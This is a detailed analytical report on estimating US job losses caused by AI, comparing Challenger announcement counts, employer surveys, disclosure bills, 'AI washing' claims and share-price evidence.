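The most serious objection is that employers may not be able to give a meaningful answer. George Borrello, a Republican state senator who voted against the New York bill, asked how anyone would know AI's impact. His example was a business that uses ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring someone to do its marketing. It is hard to say whether that counts under the "in full or in part" test. One company might report every job AI had affected and another only those it had eliminated entirely, so the sum of their estimates wouldn't mean much. The federal test is stricter, but companies would still have to decide for themselves what is substantial.

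Another concern is the New York bill's penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to report, which Borrello called very onerous. Over a full year, the penalty could reach $182,500, a trivial amount for Amazon but not for a business with 51 employees. Employers would have 90 days to fix a violation, and the state would have to reduce or waive the penalty if they did. In *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, objected less to the fine than to the bill's breadth, since it would cover virtually every large employer with operations in the state. The association also noted that Hochul had vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business.

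The federal bill has sponsors from both parties, but *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?* (Urwin, 2025) suggests that it could conflict with the Trump administration's support for AI.

Whittaker reported that Michelle Hinchey, the New York bill's Senate sponsor, justified it partly by saying that AI was responsible for almost 55,000 layoffs in 2025, nearly 5% of all layoffs nationally. That number matches Challenger's count of announced cuts, but it would be less than 0.3% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and discharges in JOLTS that year. Her overstatement arguably strengthens her case for better data.

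Borrello suggested that the labor department could survey employers instead. The federal bill would allow a similar approach. The Department of Labor could add the questions to an existing survey, and companies could comply by answering it.

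## What do employers say in surveys?

Few employers say in surveys that AI has led them to lay people off, but many more expect it to shrink their workforce. Answers from US finance chiefs in late 2025 add up to about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI. That is 3.5 times the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI from January to November, but only 0.4% of employment.

### How a survey differs from an announcement

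Companies write layoff announcements for investors, employees and reporters. In a confidential survey, they have much less to gain from looking technologically advanced or hiding an unpopular decision. Surveys also include small firms whose layoffs never make the news and firms that cut no jobs. Challenger can report that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, but not what share of employers made such cuts.

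Executives may still care what the researchers think of them. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the US executives in its survey are unpaid and take part to share their views and keep up their relationship with the Federal Reserve, among other reasons. The researchers regard the lack of payment as an advantage, because paid online surveys of executives can attract a large share of impostors. Staff at the Atlanta Fed, which runs the US part of the survey, verify each respondent's identity.

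### Layoffs so far

The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) has the newest results. In August 2026 the bank asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they had used AI in the past six months and whether they were changing their workforces because of it. Among service firms that used AI, 4% had laid off workers in response to it over those six months, while no manufacturers had.

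The same figure for service firms was 1% in 2025 and 10% in 2024, according to the New York Fed (2025). These are percentages of AI users, though, and many more firms use AI now. Multiplying by the adoption rate gives the share of all service firms:

| August survey | Service firms using AI | AI users that laid off workers because of AI | Share of all service firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
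| 2025 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 61% | 4% | 2.4% |

By this measure, AI layoffs were about as common in 2026 as in 2024. The survey covers one region and very few firms report such layoffs, so the dip in 2025 could be mostly noise.

Changes in hiring were more common than layoffs. About 15% of the service firms that used AI had hired fewer people than they would have without it, and about 13% had hired more. More than a third had retrained employees. These are shares of firms, so a company that dismissed one person counts as much as one that dismissed 500.

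In a supplement to its national Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether their use of AI is increasing or decreasing their overall employment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026. Only 2% of firms reported an AI-related decrease in employment.

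Bonney and colleagues don't make clear in their summary whether the 2% refers to all firms or only to the 18% that used AI. AI had reduced employment at about one in nine firms using it if the figure covers all firms, but at less than 0.4% of all firms if it covers only those using AI. Decreases were more common at firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it. The 2% could therefore rise as more firms do the same, although this correlation doesn't prove that it will.

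Yotzov and colleagues, including the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". More than 90% reported no effect. In the United States, 89% reported none, and the average effect, weighted toward larger employers, was a 0.09% reduction in the number of employees.

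That average allows a rough check on Challenger's count. The private sector has about 125 million jobs, so 0.09% is around 112,000 jobs over three years. Challenger attributed about 71,700 cuts to AI from May 2023 to November 2025. The two figures are surprisingly close, given that the survey's figure subtracts any jobs AI added and Challenger's doesn't. An average this near zero is imprecise, so the match may be partly luck, but the survey doesn't suggest that AI had already removed many times more jobs than employers had announced.

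### How 0.4% becomes 502,000 jobs

The finance chiefs' estimate is much larger because it is a forecast. It comes from The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The main round ran from November 11 to December 16, 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 734 financial executives, including responses to a supplementary survey.

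The survey asked how using AI would change the company's total employment in 2026. The possible answers ranged from a decrease of more than 10% to an increase of more than 10%. Baslandze and colleagues converted each answer to the midpoint of its range, so a decrease of 1% to 5% became −3%. They counted "little to no change" as zero and left out people who weren't sure.

They then weighted the answers. One weight made the sample resemble the actual mix of US firms by sector and size. Another gave bigger employers more influence, because a 3% cut removes 300 jobs at a company of 10,000 people and only three at a company of 100. Finally, they applied the results to official employment figures for each sector:

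| Sector | Expected change in jobs, 2026 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction | −57,665 | −124,403 to +9,072 |
| Low-skill services | −61,638 | −209,484 to +86,208 |
| High-skill services | −271,290 | −443,692 to −98,888 |
| Finance | −111,243 | −148,024 to −74,462 |
| **Total** | **−501,836** | **−741,394 to −262,279** |

High-skill services and finance account for about three-quarters of the expected loss. In the other two sectors, the range includes zero, so the survey results are also consistent with AI adding jobs there.

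Fortune (2026) set the total against about 125 million jobs, which gives the 0.4%, and called it a ninefold increase on the roughly 55,000 AI-attributed layoffs of 2025. But those are different measures as well as different years. The finance chiefs' own answers for 2025 averaged a change of only −0.01%, at large and small companies alike, before weighting. A fairer comparison uses Challenger's count for 2026:

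| Measure | Jobs | Share of 125 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, AI-attributed cuts, 2025 | 54,836 | 0.04% |
| Challenger, AI-attributed cuts, January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 0.11% |
| Finance chiefs, 2026, low end of range | 262,279 | 0.21% |
| Finance chiefs, 2026, central estimate | 501,836 | 0.40% |
| Finance chiefs, 2026, high end of range | 741,394 | 0.59% |

The central estimate is 3.5 times Challenger's count, and the range runs from 1.8 to 5.2 times. December's announcements will narrow the gap slightly.

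A job-loss figure can be several times Challenger's and still be a tiny share of employment because the country has so many jobs. A company with 1,000 employees that cut 0.4% of its jobs would lose four, probably by not replacing people who leave. If employers with 100 million workers between them all did the same, 400,000 jobs would disappear without any announcements.

Reduced hiring probably explains much of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce how this would happen, and the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. If the same split applied to the American estimate, about 167,000 of the 502,000 jobs would involve existing employees leaving, which isn't far above Challenger's count. The split comes from another country and a three-year forecast, so it is only suggestive.

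Other differences make Challenger's figure higher relative to the survey's. The survey gives a net figure, so growth at some companies because of AI offsets some of the cuts at others. Large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% on average, while those with fewer than 500 employees expected a tiny increase. Challenger doesn't subtract growth elsewhere, and it apparently includes overseas jobs and counts multi-year plans at once.

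The 502,000 figure is in line with the results of another survey. The American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, or 0.4% a year. The expected three-year reduction across all four countries was 0.7%. The Atlanta Fed helps to run both American surveys, so they aren't fully independent, but their questions differ.

Of the finance chiefs, 44% described some role or responsibility that AI would replace, half said it would replace none, and 6% were unsure. Fortune also wrote that the 44% planned some AI-related job cuts, but a company whose software takes over data entry may move the clerk to other work instead of laying them off. The companies that expected AI to replace roles also expected lower employment on average, though the declines were modest.

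### Cuts made before AI does the work

In a January 2026 article for Harvard Business Review, Tom Davenport and Laks Srinivasan tried to measure how common anticipatory cuts are. They surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025, according to Cheapism, a consumer website.

*The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, reports that in anticipation of AI, 39% of organisations had made low to moderate headcount reductions, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had already put to use.

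The 2% covers only large cuts, so it should be compared with the 21% for large anticipatory cuts rather than the combined 60%. By that comparison, large anticipatory cuts are still about ten times as common. It is also somewhat unclear what the 60% measures. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a later study of the same survey and describes almost 60% as having reduced or frozen hiring, which is a much milder step than cutting existing jobs.

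The results are hard to reconcile with the other surveys. In this one, 60% of employers reported having cut jobs in anticipation of AI by December 2025, yet 89% of American firms reported no effect on employment at about the same time. The wording may explain part of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the effect of *adopting* AI, so an executive who had cut staff before adopting any could truthfully report no effect. The samples also differ, since the Harvard Business Review survey covered senior executives in 11 countries, whose organisations may have been larger or keener on AI than most.

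The survey is evidence that job cuts made in anticipation of AI outnumber those made after AI is in use. It is weaker evidence that most companies have made anticipatory cuts. The survey fits what Block and Visa said about their own plans, but its percentages can't simply be applied to the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts of 2026, because they are shares of organisations, not jobs.

### How much are the answers worth?

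Only about 10% of the businesses in the Census sample responded to the AI supplement. With 117,000 responses, sampling error is a minor problem, but the results could still be biased if the firms that responded differ from those that didn't. A company in the middle of a layoff, for example, might well ignore a voluntary question about it. Weighting by industry and size doesn't remove this bias if the missing firms differ in other ways.

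The choice of firms matters even more. Angelo (2026) reported on a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforces. It covered 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, so it is weak evidence about ordinary employers. A loose question can raise the figure further by counting any expected cut, even one job at a company of 50,000. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to cause "at least some" reduction in headcount within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*.

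Surveys have also found that more employers expect AI job cuts than go on to make them. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but a year later only 14% reported reductions, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). The share expecting reductions over the following year then rose to 39%. In a New York Fed survey in August 2025, 13% of service firms expected AI layoffs within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). The bank cautioned that about the same share had expected them a year earlier and very few had followed through, HR Dive reported.

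S&P Global (2026) found that the share of businesses cutting workers because of AI over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share adding them. Among large enterprises, the gap was 8 points. Respondents expected the overall gap to narrow to 2 points in the coming year, whereas executives in some other surveys expect more cuts than have happened so far. These figures compare shares of firms, so they don't show how many jobs were lost or added.

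Yotzov and colleagues argue that the executives they surveyed are good forecasters, because firms that expect faster growth do tend to grow faster. But when one firm expected its employment to grow 10 percentage points more than another's, the actual difference a year later averaged just under 5 points. That test covers ordinary business forecasts, which executives make all the time, not forecasts of a new technology's effect. American employees, asked the same question about AI, disagreed with the executives and expected it to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years. Both groups are guessing, though executives know more about their companies' plans.

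The finance chiefs' estimate is also weak because its smallest category of change, 1% to 5%, is very coarse for measuring an average of 0.4%. Suppose all the companies expecting a reduction chose that category and none expected an increase. If they meant 1% instead of the assumed 3%, the estimate would fall to about 167,000 jobs. If they meant 5%, it would rise to about 836,000. The published range doesn't seem to allow for this uncertainty.

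Respondents may also disagree about what counts as AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys from late 2025 that estimated AI use among American firms at 18% and 78%. The 18% figure, from the Census, counts every firm equally, while the 78% figure gives more weight to large employers. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answered them. The survey that produced the 78% figure offered a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that definitions can be too technical for respondents to understand or too vague to produce a reliable count.

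"Due to AI" is even harder to define. The surveys mostly leave respondents to decide whether it covers budget reallocation or jobs lost because customers switched to AI products.

It can be unclear what a survey figure measures. In March 2026 the Atlanta Fed asked American executives how AI would affect their hiring levels over the next 12 months. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers as −0.8% for workers with college degrees and −1.1% for those without, but describes the figures both as a drop in hiring and as a drop in demand for workers. These are different quantities. A company with 1,000 employees that hires 100 people a year would hire one fewer person if hiring fell by 1%, but would need ten fewer employees if its demand for workers fell by 1%.

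Barrero and colleagues think their estimates overstate AI's harm to employment, because the estimates leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and the extra demand that higher productivity could create. Challenger's count also leaves these out.

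## Why do employers name AI, or avoid naming it?

Employers have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide AI's part in job cuts. Blaming AI can make a cut look like progress instead of a result of weak sales or past over-hiring, but it can also upset employees, unions and regulators. Share price evidence only weakly supports the common assumption among commentators that companies name AI to please investors. A forward-looking explanation may reduce the usual fall in a company's share price after a layoff announcement, but there is little sign that naming AI brings a lasting gain.

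### The case that employers overstate AI

AI washing of layoffs means presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. According to LeadDev, the research firm Forrester uses the term for companies that attribute "financially motivated cuts" to AI. AI washing is one kind of over-attribution, which means attributing cuts to AI that it did not cause. Employers can also over-attribute by mistake, if they overestimate what their software does.

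Other explanations for job cuts are often worse for the company. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, called AI "the least bad reason companies can use" in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* A company that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration, and one that blames falling sales may see investors sell its shares. Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, made a similar point to Allwork.Space (2026), adding that companies would also rather not discuss problems with immigration and policy uncertainty.

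Attributing job cuts to AI also lets executives look clever. In PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution described the message to the market as "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings."

Many layoff letters from 2025 fit this description, at least on the surface. O'Brien (2025) collected several from software companies in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*. Workday's chief executive referred to growing demand for AI, and CrowdStrike's chief executive wrote that "AI flattens our hiring curve". But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just as a pandemic hiring binge was ending, so their effects are hard to separate. The job site Indeed found that technology job postings in July 2025 were 36% below their early 2020 level. Technology postings had moved much like postings in the rest of the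 economy, including jobs with little exposure to AI. Something broader than AI was probably holding back technology hiring, at least until then.

### The Oxford Economics argument

The consultancy Oxford Economics made the best-known version of this case on January 7, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out the firm's reasoning in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*.

Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were presenting bad news as good by blaming AI for job cuts, since this "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring.

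It also reports that employers attributed nearly 55,000 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. That was more than 75% of the cuts attributed to AI since 2023, but only 4.5% of all cuts announced that year. Employers attributed 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs each month, so AI's share of job losses was small even if every company was telling the truth.

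If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, each remaining worker would produce more and productivity growth should be speeding up. Oxford found that productivity growth had generally slowed, as it tends to when the economy weakens. The firm accepted that new technologies can take years to raise productivity, but concluded that companies were still mostly experimenting with AI.

Finally, Oxford looked at graduates, whose entry-level office jobs seem especially exposed to AI. Unemployment among US graduates peaked at 5.5% in March 2025. Oxford thought a weak economy and a glut of degree-holders were more likely causes than AI, since the share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a university education had reached 35% by 2019.

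This is a good argument against the idea that AI was causing mass unemployment in 2025, but a much weaker argument that employers were misdescribing their layoffs. If AI had taken over the work of all 55,000 people, output per worker would have risen by roughly 0.04%, too little to detect in national statistics. Even the larger number of AI cuts in 2026 is too small for the test to detect.

Employers attributed fewer than one in twenty job cuts to AI in 2025, and openly blamed the economy for more than four times as many. AI's small share is also some evidence against the view that it is an attractive excuse for layoffs.

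Surveys of executives don't settle the matter either. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that most executives said AI had not affected labor productivity. But most of these executives were not blaming AI for layoffs. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity, while layoffs tied to AI announcements did. That link does not necessarily support the companies' explanation, because dismissing people for any reason can raise output per employee for a while.

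### Sam Altman on AI washing

According to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has acknowledged that technology executives frequently use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Bose took this paraphrase from a newsletter, so "frequently" may not be Altman's word.

Altman's view is somewhat credible because OpenAI's customers include many of these companies, and a seller of AI might be expected to welcome stories about how much work it can do. But OpenAI also has an obvious interest in not being blamed for unemployment, and Altman is in no position to know why other companies dismissed people. His remark is therefore better evidence that the suspicion is common in the industry than that it is correct.

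### The case that employers understate AI

Under-attribution means not naming AI as the reason for a cut that AI caused. In 2025, Andy Challenger suspected that some companies were using vaguer words to keep AI layoffs out of the press. In the July 2026 report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, he said that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away".

He gave this as the reason companies had gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively. It can't be the whole reason, because employees presumably disliked the idea in 2025 too, so something else must have changed. Investors may have become keener on AI, or companies that were hiring less may have stopped worrying about putting off applicants. AI may also have been doing more of the work.

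Naming AI could plausibly worsen the harm that layoffs do to morale. Employees who survive a layoff may be less committed or perform less well afterwards, according to research cited in *Stock investors' reaction to layoff announcements* (Eshghi and Astvansh, 2023). If a company cuts 200 jobs because it lost a contract, the remaining staff can hope that the trouble is over. But if it says that software now does the work, they may reasonably wonder who is next, and the people with the best prospects elsewhere can leave first.

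Unions give employers a more specific reason not to name AI. If Montefiore said that AI software had replaced the nurses, management would have to meet with their union, so the hospital has a reason to deny that AI was involved whether or not it was. The union has a reason to claim that AI was involved, since the claim might get it the meeting.

Disclosure laws could have a similar effect, as Andy Challenger expects. As more states follow New York in asking employers about automation, lawyers and reporters will be able to compare a company's boasts to investors with its answers on an official form.

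Customers also affect whether employers name AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, promoted AI's ability to replace workers and froze hiring, then reversed the freeze in May 2025. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying it was critical for customers to know "there will always be a human if you want". A company that had called its cuts a restructuring could have rehired people with much less embarrassment.

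A company can respond to both sets of incentives by telling different audiences different things. Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026) quotes a June 2025 blog post in which Amazon's chief executive wrote about generative AI and the company's workforce. He later denied that AI had driven the company's October 2025 cuts. Both statements could be true, since the blog post was about the future.

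Nobody knows whether employers overstate AI's role in job cuts more than they understate it. Overstatement is easier to study because it leaves a public claim that people can check, while a company that doesn't mention AI leaves almost no evidence. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from professors, analysts and consultants, and very little comes from the managers who write the announcements.

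### Do investors reward the AI explanation?

Economists test claims like this with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use that to predict the return for the few days around an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference, called the excess return, shows whether the news moved the share price, provided no other important news about the company came out at the same time.

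The largest older study is Farber and Hallock (2008), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*. They collected 4,273 layoff announcements from the Wall Street Journal for 1970 to 1999, all by companies that had been in the Fortune 500, and measured excess returns over three days. Shares fell by 0.3% on average, and the size of the fall depended on the reason the company gave:

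| Stated reason | Average excess return, 1970s | Average excess return, 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Slump in demand | −0.86% | −0.41% |
| Cost issues | −0.87% | +0.29% |
| Reorganisation | −0.11% | +0.20% |
| Plant closing | −0.04% | −1.50% |
| All announcements | −0.59% | −0.06% |

Over the whole period, companies that cited reorganisation did about half a percentage point better than those that cited a slump in demand. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $50 million, which could be a reason to cite reorganisation.

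But the wording doesn't account for all of that, because companies that blame a slump are usually in one, and investors react to the slump as well as to the explanation. The stated reason was also a poor predictor of individual returns. Together with the decade and the closeness of other company news, it explained only about 1% of the variation.

Eshghi and Astvansh combined 78 studies covering 34,594 announcements and found an average fall of 0.55%. Investors penalised layoffs that looked like a reaction to trouble, such as falling demand, but on average did not react to those that looked like forward planning, such as cost cutting. If AI counts as forward planning, a company that names it could usually expect, at most, to avoid a small loss.

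Investors react badly to some forward-looking explanations, however. The University of Guelph's *Tone, Messenger of Layoff Announcements Impact Shareholder Reaction* (2019) describes a study of 388 Canadian announcements from 2006 to 2015, which found that share prices fell the next day when companies justified job cuts as protection from future harm. An employer that says it must shrink now to survive the age of AI makes a fairly similar argument.

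These findings also conflict with a common account of how markets used to behave. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that share prices once rose on news of layoffs, that companies took advantage by announcing "phantom layoffs" they never carried out, and that prices stopped rising a few decades ago, when investors caught on. Farber and Hallock found nearly the reverse, with an average reaction that was clearly negative in the 1970s and had faded to about zero by the 1990s.

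Newer evidence is more directly relevant but much less rigorous. In late 2025 analysts at Goldman Sachs examined companies that gave "benign" reasons for recent layoffs, such as restructuring driven by automation and technology. Those companies' shares fell by an average of 2%, according to Clifford, whose article doesn't give the number of companies or the time window. The analysts thought investors didn't believe the companies. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at others in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly.

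CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 were trading an average of about 25% below their share price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs.co. Nike had fallen about 35% since January, and Salesforce about 32% since September 2025. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) reported the same count and treated it as a sign that investors no longer believed that AI layoffs would cut costs. It added that Gartner research found layoffs did not improve returns on AI investment.

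The count of 13 out of 23 doesn't show that, because 23 coin tosses would produce 13 or more heads about a third of the time. The 25% covers only the companies whose shares fell. If the other ten had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average change for the whole group would be zero. The changes are also raw price movements over periods of up to eight months, so they include the effects of other events. For example, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that on February 12 investors sold shares in companies they thought AI might put out of business. A software company's shares could have fallen then for reasons unrelated to how it explained a layoff.

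Success stories are no better as evidence, because people remember large share-price jumps for being unusual. Gentic.news reports that shares in one firm, apparently Block, jumped 24% after it cut 4,000 workers and credited AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) mentions that shares in the shoemaker Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI, but Allbirds was changing its whole business.

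Markets do not seem to reliably reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. No event study seems to have isolated these layoffs yet, so this conclusion could change. Nobody can observe the same cut at the same company with two different explanations, which would be the ideal comparison. The older research suggests that a good explanation might improve the market reaction by up to half a percentage point over a bad one.

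The investor motive could still be real, because it depends on what executives believe. Cappelli thinks they mention AI "because that's what they think investors want to hear". Clifford cites a colleague's observation that having fewer employees has become a badge of honor among chief executives of large companies. An executive who thinks this way might cite AI even if doing so did nothing for the share price.

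### The reply to the charge of AI washing

Some accusations of AI washing assume that AI could not have done the work. According to ContentGrip's *Are layoffs really about AI?*, Forrester reported in January 2026 that many companies citing AI had no mature systems ready to take over the jobs, and estimated that only 6% of US jobs would be automated by 2030. But AI models became far more capable during 2026, so a January judgement is a poor guide to cuts announced in November.

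Forrester's forecast is a weak objection, because someone could accept it and still believe every announcement that attributed job cuts to AI. Six percent of US private-sector jobs is about 8 million, more than fifty times the number of cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026.

Differences between industries also give some support to the companies that cite AI. About half of technology companies' layoff discussions over two reporting quarters mentioned AI, according to Goldman Sachs. Finance and real estate companies, which report some of the highest rates of AI use, were also more likely to mention it when discussing layoffs. If AI were only a fashionable excuse, companies that barely used it should have cited it just as often.

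Goldman Sachs also found that managers usually start talking about AI and their workforce some time before they talk about layoffs. This is mild evidence that AI is not a last-minute excuse, though a company could prepare an excuse in advance.

Companies that talk about AI and jobs seem to act on it. Goldman's Walker found that they had cut their job openings more sharply than other companies in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but a company in financial trouble would also cut openings. Across the whole economy, Walker found no relationship between exposure to AI and job losses.

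When companies that sell AI attribute job cuts to it, their claims are hard to judge. They have the best access to AI and the most employees who know how to use it, so they may well be the first to need fewer people. Salesforce cut 4,000 workers in September 2025 and said that its Agentforce bots had replaced some support engineers, a much more specific claim than most. But Salesforce also sells Agentforce to other companies, so saying that it replaced Salesforce's own staff is good advertising.

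Calling budget reallocation AI washing, as critics sometimes do, seems unfair if the company is open about it. Autodesk, which cut 1,350 jobs in 2025, said one reason was the need to shift resources and "accelerate investments" in AI. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in the first seven months of that year while its profits rose sharply, as O'Brien noted, so weak demand is not an obvious explanation. The rapid growth in capital spending that made Goldman's analysts suspicious could also partly be spending on AI. In such cases AI is a real reason for the cut even though it does none of the dismissed employees' work, but citing it is misleading if the company lets people think AI does that work.

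Another objection is that companies that adopted AI intensively increased their workforces by 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports this figure and presents it as proof that chief executives are blaming AI falsely. The figure doesn't prove that, because growing companies may be more likely to invest in AI, and some of the companies could have cut jobs because of AI even if workforces grew on average.

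### How to tell a sincere explanation from a convenient one

Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast say a credible plan has to name the work that AI changes, according to an October 2026 report in Human Resources Director. By that standard, Salesforce's explanation was fairly good because it named a product and a type of job, while Workday's, which cited rising demand for AI, was poor.

Naming the work is only a start, because a company can name a task without having automated it. Other evidence would help to judge a single case:

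| What to check | Fits a sincere explanation | Fits a convenient one |
|---|---|---|
| The software | It was already in use, or had passed a trial | The employer had not chosen or tested any |
| The jobs cut | They are in the teams whose work the software does | They are spread across the company |
| The work afterwards | Fewer people handle the same amount, without more errors or delays | Backlogs grow, or the remaining staff work longer hours |
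| Replacements | The posts stay empty | The employer rehires, or sends the work to contractors or abroad |
| Finances beforehand | Sales and profits were healthy | Sales were falling, or staff numbers had grown much faster than sales |
| Other statements | Investors, employees and officials hear the same reason | The reason changes with the audience |

How the work is done after the layoffs is probably the most informative evidence, but outsiders can rarely see it. Listed companies publish their finances, but those can't show whether AI caused the cuts, because a company with falling sales may also have automated some of its work.

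TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that, in some studies, roughly a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI rehired some of them or regretted the decision. This shows that many companies were wrong about what AI could do, but they may have been sincere when they named it as the reason for the cuts. A company that only wanted an excuse would have had less reason for regret.

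The best evidence of whether an employer was sincere in naming AI would be internal documents from before the announcement. They could show whether managers set a savings target first and later chose AI as a convenient explanation, or tested the software, worked out how many hours it saved and then decided how many people they needed. In the second case, the explanation was sincere even if their calculations were wrong. Such documents might come out in a lawsuit or a union grievance, but companies have little reason to publish them.

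Job cuts made in anticipation of AI are the hardest to judge, because no work has been automated yet when they are announced. An employer can still say which tasks it expects AI to take over and by when, so that anyone could check on that date whether it had.

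## How many of these jobs were lost because of AI?

The number of announced job cuts that AI caused from January to November 2026 could be well below or well above Challenger's count of 142,393, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. Independent studies provide clearer evidence about hiring than about layoffs. The best of them find that companies using AI hire fewer people, especially for entry-level work, and most find little or no increase in dismissals.

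### A test for cause

AI caused a job cut if the employer would not have made that cut at that time without AI. This doesn't depend on the reason the employer gave or on whether software now does the work.

The words "at that time" matter because AI can make a cut happen earlier than it otherwise would have. If a company would have closed a call centre in 2028 but closes it in 2026 because of a chatbot, AI caused the 2026 cut. But the staff lost two years of work, since their jobs would have ended in 2028 anyway.

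Asking whether a job would have been lost "without AI" is more useful if we remove only the AI that affects that employer, whether the employer, a rival or a customer uses it, and leave the rest of the economy as it was. If nobody had ever developed AI, the whole economy would look different, and some of the jobs that companies cut in 2026 might never have existed.

The test gives an odd answer when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose an insurer loses a contract that paid for 100 claims handlers in the same month that its new AI software becomes able to do their work. Either event alone would have eliminated the jobs, so by this test neither caused the cut. Such cases may be fairly common, since employers often give several reasons for a cut.

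AI can also be responsible for only some of the job cuts in a plan. If a manufacturer cuts 15,000 jobs but without AI would have cut 9,000 through ordinary automation, then AI caused 6,000 of the cuts. Challenger could still record all 15,000 under AI.

### Five situations

| Situation | Did AI cause the cut? | Does Challenger record it under AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Yes, unless the employer would have cut the job anyway | If the employer names AI |
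| The employer expects AI to do the work | Yes, even if the expectation proves wrong | If the employer names AI |
| The employer moves the salary to AI spending | Yes, if it would otherwise have kept the job | If the employer names AI |
| Customers leave for an AI product | Yes, even if the employer uses no AI | Unclear, since "Demand Downturn" would also fit |
| AI is only the public explanation | No | Yes |

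Challenger's AI label mainly separates employers that named AI from employers that didn't, so the AI row can contain cuts from all five situations.

Even a well-known case can be hard to classify. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the company's roles unnecessary. The cuts belong in the first row of the table if AI tools were already doing that work in February 2026, and in the second if Dorsey was mostly counting on them to do it soon. AI caused the cuts either way, but in the second case Block might have to rehire people if the tools fall short.

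Some companies are more likely than others to be cutting jobs to pay for AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI cut labor spending by $1 for every $0.03 they spent on AI. At that rate, a business that saves $100,000 in salary spends about $3,000 on AI, so it is replacing labor with something cheaper rather than cutting jobs to afford the software. A company that builds data centres, however, may well need the salary money to help pay for them. Companies worldwide will put more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital spending in 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

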